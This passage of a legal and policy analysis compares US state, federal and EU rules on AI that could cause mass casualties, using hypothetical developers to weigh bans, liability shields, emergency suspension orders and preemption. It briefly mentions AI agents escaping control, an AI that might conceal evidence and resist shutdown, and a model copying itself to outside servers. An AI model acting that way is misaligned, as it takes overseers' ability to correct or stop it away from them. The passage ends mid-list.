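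The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained a shorter version of SB 1047's ban. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying one. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. Civil penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have set for a model that used $100 million of computing.

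The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, so a court could have stopped a release before anyone was hurt. Preventing harm is the best argument for a ban, because if a model can help someone start a pandemic, a later penalty cannot undo the deaths, and the company may not have enough money to compensate the families. In a summary published by the New York State Senate, the bill's sponsors described its requirements as "commonsense safeguards" against automated crime and biological weapons.

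But a ban requires someone to judge a risk before there is much evidence about it, and the act did not define "unreasonable". Unlike SB 1047, it gave courts no list of factors to consider. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill left the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. This overstates the power somewhat, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. Even so, a developer unsure whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster was acceptable might have held back a model that could speed up medical research.

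A ban by one state would also have given limited protection. A company based elsewhere could have avoided the ban by withholding its model from New Yorkers and releasing it in New Jersey, and an attacker there could still have used the model to make a pathogen.

### Harm through an intervening human

Most of the weapons cases that worry legislators involve a human attacker. The RAISE Act as passed contained a special rule for them. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as a result of the developer's activities only if it met three conditions:

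- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols.

Cedar's case would probably meet the first condition if the attackers could not have made the nerve agent without expert help. The third condition would depend on evidence, such as whether a rival's filter would have blocked the suspect's questions.

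The second condition is much harder to apply. Almost none of Cedar's users want to kill anyone, so Cedar could argue that an attack was possible but not probable. The attorney general would reply that the act asked about the consequences of releasing the model to everyone. Suppose that 100 million people use it and each has a one-in-50-million chance of carrying out an attack with its help. The expected number of attacks is 2, and if users act independently, the chance of at least one is

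1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%.

Any particular user is therefore extremely unlikely to carry out an attack, but someone probably will. A court could have found the condition met if it considered all the users together, but probably not if it considered only the attacker. The act did not specify which approach to take, so whether the ban covered misuse at all could have depended on how a court read this clause.

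### What the negotiation removed

An early version of the bill required outside audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the vote because of industry opposition, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The text that passed in June 2025 kept the ban, the injunctions and the larger penalties.

Hochul went further in the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026. It dropped the ban, so New York can no longer stop a release because the model is too dangerous, and it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced New York's definition of critical harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk, and so removed the rule on intervening humans. The amendment narrowed the duty to report near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights. Developers can now largely satisfy the New York law with the documents they prepare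 for California.

Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. She signed the replacement eight days after that, so New York may have had a ban on unreasonably dangerous models for about a week, though nothing suggests that anyone enforced it.

### The Illinois liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release.

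The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its security practices. As under SB 53, the developer chose how strict these would be. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor the model for critical harm after release, but the developer had to follow it only "prior to the release". A developer could therefore have promised to watch for attackers, stopped a week after release to save money, and kept the liability shield unless a court found that decision reckless.

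A developer could also qualify in easier ways. It did not need a new protocol or report if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between its new model and one it had already evaluated. If it had a similar protocol, it could instead agree to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or let a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with "another state's substantially similar" framework also counted. OpenAI could therefore have argued that complying with California's SB 53, a disclosure law that does not change victims' rights, protected it from claims by victims in Illinois.

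OpenAI had earlier sought this kind of mutual recognition for a different purpose. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat companies that met federal or international frameworks as complying with its own rules (Lehane, 2025). This would have spared companies duplicate paperwork in California, whereas under SB 3444 such recognition would also have determined whether the families of the dead could recover damages.

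### A careless mistake that kills 120 people

Suppose a company called Dogwood has published a protocol that requires it to test its weapons filter once before each release. The filter passes on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer rewrites some code to make the model faster and accidentally stops the filter from reading text inside images. Nobody repeats the test, which would have cost $200,000. Dogwood releases the model on Wednesday with its transparency report. A group later uploads photographs of handwritten notes, gets expert help from the model with a nerve agent, and kills 120 people.

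A jury could well find Dogwood negligent, because a careful company retests a safety feature after changing the code around it. Recklessness generally requires knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Nobody at Dogwood knew that the filter had failed, so its conduct was probably not reckless.

If a court valued each family's loss at $5 million, the claims would total

120 × $5 million = $600 million.

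The families might fail to prove causation. If they had a 40% chance of winning, their claims against Dogwood would be worth $240 million on average. Under SB 3444, they would be worth nothing. The families could still sue the attackers, who almost certainly could not pay.

The shield would also have changed Dogwood's reasons for repeating the test. Suppose that skipping it added one chance in 1,000 of an attack like this. Without the shield, the expected cost to Dogwood of skipping it is

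0.001 × $240 million = $240,000,

which is more than the $200,000 price of the test. With the shield, Dogwood would save the $200,000 and face no extra damages. It might still run the test because its staff care about safety or because a disaster would ruin its reputation, but the law would have stopped adding to those reasons.

The table assumes that Dogwood spent $1 billion on computing and that this was its first violation.

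| Text | Most that Dogwood could owe the state under the text | Families' negligence claims against Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $100 million, if it failed to take reasonable care | Unchanged |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million, if the release created an unreasonable risk | Unchanged |
| California SB 53 | $0, or $1 million if its report carelessly misstated the filter's condition | Unchanged |
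| Illinois SB 3444 | $0 | Barred |

If the engineer had warned a manager about the gap and the manager had released the model anyway, Dogwood would probably have lost the shield. So its liability would have depended on what its staff knew, and often on what they had written down. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage employees from recording their doubts.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, raised a related objection to the bill in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). She said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that intentional wrongdoing involving AI would be very hard to prove. Recklessness would be somewhat easier to prove, but Dogwood's case shows how much ordinary carelessness would meet neither standard.

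### OpenAI, Anthropic and the end of the bill

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, and the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", Transformer reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. He told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

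Anthropic announced its opposition in April 2026. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Anthropic instead supported the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. Cutinello reported in the Daily Line that the bill applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot developers with at least $25 million. Munis reported that it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

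In May, OpenAI's representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align safety rules with emerging national standards. The company had not previously commented on the provision, and some people had mistaken its silence for an endorsement.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish a protocol or a report. Publishing was only a condition of protection from liability, so without that protection the bill would have given companies almost no reason to publish. The only violation it defined was making a false or misleading statement in a certificate about an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI may have cared more about harmonisation than about liability, but the bill also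 rewarded developers that met the harmonised standard by protecting them from liability.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which Transformer describes as the successor to SB 3261. The final act creates no new right for injured children or anyone else to sue. SB 3444 had by then missed its deadline. The Senate had extended the deadline three times before sending the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

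Of the Illinois bills, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) came closest to an ordinary liability rule. Rather than shielding AI developers, it would have set rules for suing them over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A business that made material and substantial changes to a developer's product could have become liable as if it were the developer. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who also sponsored SB 315, introduced the bill the day after Cunningham filed SB 3444.

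### Shields that rely on someone else's judgement

SB 3444 let developers write the standard that would protect them. Two other proposals involved outsiders more heavily.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. An expert certifier could have required Dogwood to retest its filter after every change, and updated its requirements faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But developers would have chosen among certifiers, which might have competed for their business by being lenient. Newsom signed a later version of SB 813 in September 2026, so the defence proposed in 2025 may not be current Californian law.

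A state can also use outside assessors without offering protection from lawsuits. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits but does not affect victims' claims. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems, according to Transformer.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would have protected a developer from liability when a doctor, lawyer or similar professional used its system to serve a client, provided that the developer published documents explaining how the system worked and where it failed. Reckless developers would have lost this protection. The bill had no casualty threshold, so it could have covered harm to one patient or the deaths of 500 patients whose hospitals relied on a model's recommended doses.

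The RISE Act has a better rationale than SB 3444 because the professional can check the system's answer, and the patient can still sue the doctor or the hospital. Making the professional responsible may also encourage more checking. The argument weakens as models improve, because a doctor who has seen a system give the right answer 9,999 times will not check the next one very carefully, and may not be able to. In a nerve agent attack, no professional would check the model's answer before it was used, and an imprisoned attacker could not compensate victims the way an insured hospital could.

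### Disasters too large to insure

A better argument for a shield is that the worst disasters would cause more harm than a developer could pay for. Suppose Dogwood is worth $50 billion and its model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. At $5 million per death, the claims come to $500 billion, ten times what the company could pay, so most of the victims' losses would go unpaid. Any disaster with more than 10,000 deaths would cost Dogwood everything it has, so the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to prevent the very worst ones.

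Insurance may not cover the damages that a developer can't pay. Insurers set prices from past losses, and no AI disaster of this kind has happened. They also rely on customers not all having accidents at once, but every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one newly discovered exploit could lead to many attacks. A developer that can't get insurance might abandon a useful model or sell itself to a larger company. A small open-weight developer would be especially exposed, because it earns little from each user and can't control what users do. On this view, the state should give up a claim that victims could never fully collect in exchange for better precautions.

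That argument would support shielding developers from liability for ruinous losses if they took strict precautions. But SB 3444's protection began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, even when the company could easily cover the loss, as Dogwood could have paid the $600 million for its 120 victims. In exchange, the company only had to follow a protocol it had written itself, and only until the day of release.

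A legislature worried about uninsurable claims could instead cap a developer's total liability and require the developer to carry insurance up to the cap, as many countries do for nuclear plants, or collect money from the whole industry for a compensation fund. SB 3444 included none of these measures. The losses would have stayed with victims' families, who are much less able than an AI company to insure against a nerve agent attack.

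## What would the bills before Congress add?

Two proposals would give the federal government a legal way to stop a frontier model before it kills anyone, a power that the enacted laws give no state. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order the stop, while a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge. Both use SB 53's figures, so the threshold of more than 50 casualties would help determine whether the government may act. In the state laws, the threshold mostly determines which risks a company must plan for.

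Other bills would help victims sue, require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems, or ban superintelligent systems. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The U.S. House bill's definition of catastrophic risk differs from the one in California's SB 53 in how it treats help with weapons. It includes cyber weapons, and the model's help must be "not publicly available" but need not be expert-level. A gang that used a model to build hacking software and checked every step would probably fall outside SB 53 but inside the federal bill. The bill also requires any loss of control to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

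The heaviest duties would fall on "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. They would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The organisation would report at least every six months. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, and the federal verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

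The bill does define good enough. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This is a much easier test than it sounds. Take Cedar, the imaginary developer that could spend $10 million on testing and cut the chance of a nerve agent attack from 3% to 1%. Without the testing, the expected loss from 60 deaths is

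0.03 × $822 million = $24.7 million.

If the model brings the world $2 billion in benefits, they outweigh that risk about 80 times, and Cedar could pass without running the tests, even though the tests would cost $10 million and prevent $16.4 million in expected losses. A negligence court would usually ask whether the extra precaution was worth its cost, but the bill's definition compares only total benefits with total risk. The Commerce Department might correct this in the minimum requirements it would write for frameworks and assessments.

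Failing the test is not itself a violation. If the verifier finds a serious weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe the corrective steps it "has taken or intends to take", and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or missing a report, but none for leaving the weakness in place. The verifier has a reason to be strict because it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be too dangerous. The department can directly force the developer to fix the problem only through an emergency order, which requires an imminent risk.

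Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed independent verifiers, praised the bill but asked for this gap to be closed. It wants the government to have tools to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

An emergency order can cover any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and can suspend training and internal use as well as public release. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and can do so without first warning the company if there is no time.

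If the secretary serves an order on 1 June, the developer has until 11 June to ask for a hearing. The Commerce Department itself conducts the hearing, where the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses by 16 July unless the secretary replaces it with a final order, which requires a written finding with its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings.

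The developer couldn't challenge the provisional order in court until there was a final one, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. Its main product could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It usually wouldn't bind someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded an open-weight model and ran it at home, so an order against an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

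### Anthropic's draft and the judge in Washington

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic was circulating its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, but not on terms that depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the department could not shut down a model on its own, even after concluding that the danger was imminent.

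| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the risk | Licensed verifiers at very large developers; incident reports from developers and the public | Registered evaluators |
| Time to tell the Commerce Department | 72 hours after finding an imminent risk | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in the District of Columbia, at the department's request |
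| What someone must show | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk on SB 53's scale |
| Sources of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before any suspension |

Cedar's model helped a group make a nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon. On the reported wording, the list of sources in Anthropic's draft would not let anyone suspend the model, even while the group was asking it how to make more, unless the model had also evaded its developer's control or was carrying out a cyberattack.

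Involving a judge would not necessarily slow the process, because under ordinary federal procedure a court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The larger difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge to suspend the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would decide only whether the secretary's final order was arbitrary or unlawful, and judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions.

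The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export-control restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 and that the company restored access on 1 July. The Trump administration had also banned the company from the Pentagon in February. A developer in that position has a commercial interest in making a cabinet secretary go through a judge to block its models, but anyone who worries that an administration could use a safety power against a company it dislikes might also want that requirement.

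Both texts address that worry by closing off other ways to restrict a model. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department and officer from suspending one. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls on a different ground, such as keeping a model out of foreign hands, so the government would have some room to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

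Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, according to CNA. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and it clearly is weaker on the power to halt. Anthropic's draft is stronger on whistleblowers. Business Today reports that it would require protections for them, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

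The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as a limited measure. Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a statement from his office that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" and that regulation should keep pace without undermining American innovation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The columnist thought it might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or the big technology companies.

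### Can anyone prove an imminent risk before people are hurt?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this test is easy to meet, because a risk can be present even when no deaths are imminent. The secretary would need to show only that the danger exists now. For example, a released model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen presents that danger every day.

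A developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and would argue for the word's ordinary meaning, that an attack is about to occur. If every present catastrophic risk qualified, the secretary could suspend any model whose developer had admitted in its own framework that the model was dangerous.

Dogwood, the company whose engineer accidentally broke its weapons filter, shows how much depends on this. Suppose Dogwood discovers the fault two days after release, before anyone has exploited it, and decides to leave the model online while it works on a repair. Suppose also that an unrepaired model has a 12% chance each year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. If the danger is constant, the chance of an attack in any particular week is about 0.25%. Over five years it is

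1 − 0.88^5 ≈ 47%.

On the narrow reading, the secretary could almost never act, because an attack is very unlikely in any given week. Attackers hide the evidence that one is imminent, such as messages from a group nearly ready to release a pathogen. By the time the secretary had such evidence, arresting the group would probably do more good than suspending the model.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem under federal hazardous-waste law, which lets people sue over an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the threat must exist now, though its effects may come later. Leaking drums beside a reservoir can qualify before anyone is ill. If a court read the FRONTIER Act in the same way, Dogwood's faulty filter could qualify before anyone is harmed. The government could prove the risk by showing that the model has the dangerous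 ability, the safeguard has failed, and people can use the model now.

That seems the best reading, because "imminent" would then limit the power without making it useless. It would exclude a model whose safeguards still hold, and probably one that is dangerous only in theory because nobody outside a secure laboratory can access it. But a company facing the loss of its main product would dispute the word's meaning, and Congress could avoid that dispute by listing the three facts in the definition.

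Loss of control is easier to prove than misuse because the model's behaviour provides evidence. An official who could see the logs during an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have to guess at anyone's intentions. The official would still need to show that the agents could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, which a break-in at one company doesn't establish. If the same agents had started probing hospital networks, the case would be fairly strong even before any patient was harmed.

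Anthropic's draft would leave a judge to interpret the same word, and apparently pairs it with "foreseeable". Since the department would have to ask for the suspension, doubts about the meaning would tend to favour the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act before any dispute about the meaning was resolved.

Neither power would cover a model that was recommending fatal doses to hospital patients, even if deaths were imminent, because both bills, like SB 53, count only deaths caused in the ways they list. The FRONTIER Act would not stop officials from using any other powers they have over the hospitals or the software.

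### Off switches and a ban on superintelligence

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain methods for suspending or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Without such methods, an order to suspend a model would achieve little. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

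Like the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, this is most useful when someone has the power to demand action. It would not help with downloaded copies, or with copies a model made of itself on servers the developer didn't control.

The argument for acting earlier is stronger if such copies are the main worry. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". The legislation they unveiled on 23 September would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

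According to the summary that WLRN quotes, the announced definition covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. It includes no casualty figures. A ban on development would apply before such a system existed. Supporters can argue that waiting for evidence of an imminent risk makes no sense if the system could conceal the evidence and resist a shutdown.

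However, the word "match" makes the ban very broad. It could cover a system no more capable than an ordinary person, far below what most people mean by superintelligence. It is also unclear whether a system must match humans at everything or only at most tasks, and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. A developer needs to know this before it starts training, when it can't yet test the model. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold doesn't have this problem.

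### Bills that would change who pays

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. An injured person could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue.

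That bill has no special rule or threshold for mass deaths. One person harmed by a chatbot could sue under it, and so could each of the 60 families in Cedar's case. Each death would add a claim, so the developer's expense would still rise with the death toll. The bill would also cover the hospital patients whom every catastrophic-risk definition leaves out.

The bill would give Cedar's families only limited help. They could argue that a better filter was a reasonable alternative design, but they would still have to connect the missing filter to deaths that a group of attackers deliberately caused. The bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so it would not help victims whose claims exceeded the company's assets.

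Two more liability proposals appeared in Congress in October 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act. If it covers only AI agents, as its name suggests, it would matter more to the families of patients killed in a cyberattack that an agent carried out unsupervised than to the families in the Cedar case, where people carried out the nerve agent attack. A House draft of 7 October would make it easier to sue developers, which would matter to victims of single accidents as well as disasters.

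The FRONTIER Act doesn't set rules on what developers owe victims, but it would shield licensed verifiers from liability. A verifier would be immune from all claims for losses that result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. A verifier that complied with its duties and the department's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

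If a verifier carelessly overlooked Dogwood's broken filter and 120 people died, their families could sue Dogwood but not the verifier. If the attack had killed or seriously injured only 40, the more natural reading is that no catastrophic risk materialised, so the verifier would have no immunity. Like Illinois SB 3444, then, the bill oddly protects a defendant only once enough people are hurt.

This shield is easier to justify than SB 3444's. A verifier is likely to be a small organisation that earns a fee and has no share in the model's profits, and a single disaster could generate claims many times larger than its worth. Few organisations would apply for a licence if they faced that liability. Families also keep their claims against the developer, which made the decisions and can pay more. But a careless verifier would risk only its licence and reputation, and it could lose the licence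 only after the department noticed the failure.

### Which state rules would give way?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable laws, most rules for companies that merely use AI, protections for children, or a state's own purchases of AI systems.

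| State rule | Likely result under H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports | Gives way |
| Incident reports to state agencies | Gives way |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Gives way |
| Ownership statements in New York and Illinois | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protections | Probably survive |
| General laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance | Survive |
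| Ordinary suits for damages | Survive |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the general laws in the sixth row, so the bill should not end it. Negligence suits also rely on generally applicable law. A developer might object to a claim that it should have warned the public about its model, since a warning is a form of disclosure. The families would have a good reply, because the bill makes an exception for generally applicable laws.

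A court would probably apply the clause to all three enacted laws, because the bill stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Developers and states could still argue about the word "new", and California might claim that the duties in SB 53 are no longer new.

States would keep some role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the federal incident reports and could sue for the federal penalties. The federal penalties are larger than the state penalties because each day counts as a separate violation. If Cedar reported the nerve agent attack 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in each of the three states.

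The bill would still leave a gap in incident reporting for models below the compute threshold. Its ban on state incident-reporting rules covers incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. If a company trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations and lost control of it, no federal law would require a report, and no state could require one through a law aimed at AI developers. The Commerce Department couldn't close this gap by regulation, because the bill allows it to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it.

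However, the bill doesn't clearly stop a state from banning a dangerous model. New York's original ban on deployment did not require disclosure, audits or incident reports. If New York passed it again, a developer could argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system for emergency orders, and courts sometimes strike down state laws for such conflicts even where Congress has not expressly displaced them.

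Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules in the same three areas, according to Business Today. In June the company had said that Congress should displace state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposed framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it and would let states give people more protection.

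Trahan has since moved toward that position. On 19 November she released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This raises the question of who decides which laws are more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than the federal 72 hours, but its whistleblower protections have no counterpart in the July bill. Comparing whole statutes would therefore give a different answer from comparing them clause by clause, and an outline can't settle which method courts should use.

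Industry groups want a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. This argument has limited force for catastrophic-risk laws, which put their heaviest duties on very large companies and are nearly identical in the three states that have them.

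At the same debate Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year preemption period, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The period comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June before splitting it into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, as introduced, has no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

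### Prospects in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. No hearing appears to have taken place by early December. The year-end defence bill is the one most likely to include AI legislation before Congress adjourns, but the AI provisions being discussed for it concern exports of advanced chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

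Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Frank Pallone is in line to become chairman of Energy and Commerce (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would weaken preemption, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit duties for systems that help build their own successors.

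Without Republican votes, Trahan's bill would pass the House but probably go no further. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In September, President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been drafting a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which may have a better chance of attracting Republican votes.

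## How do the European Union and other jurisdictions treat AI that could kill many people?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict a dangerous general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, without having to predict any number of deaths. The US Congress is still debating this kind of power. The EU's AI Act covers pandemics, nerve agents and runaway cyberattacks under the open-ended term "systemic risk". Once harm has happened, one death is enough to require a report.

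South Korea, China and the United Kingdom have no casualty threshold in their AI rules either.

### Systemic risks and serious incidents

Under the act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the companies and people who build on or use a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

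A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen easily fits this definition. The hospital patients who die because a model recommends the wrong dose are a harder case, because a weaker model would presumably get more doses wrong, so the risk doesn't look specific to the most capable models. But the act's preamble lists "major accidents" as an example of systemic risk, so a company and the Commission could reasonably disagree about whether the company had to plan for those deaths.

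The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the articles as amended in July 2026, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption would not cover it, but the Commission could still designate it. The Commission can also change the threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. The act has no revenue test, so the laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would have the full duties once it put its model on the European market.

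A provider (the act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) then has four additional duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, protect it against theft, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The last duty goes further than California's SB 53, because a provider can break the law by having inadequate safeguards even if it did everything it had promised.

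A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The first of the 500 hospital deaths would therefore be reportable in Europe, whereas California probably wouldn't require a report even after all 500. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would also be reportable in Europe if the provider has reason to think the chatbot contributed.

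### What the Code of Practice adds

The act contains little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, supplies it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

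- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
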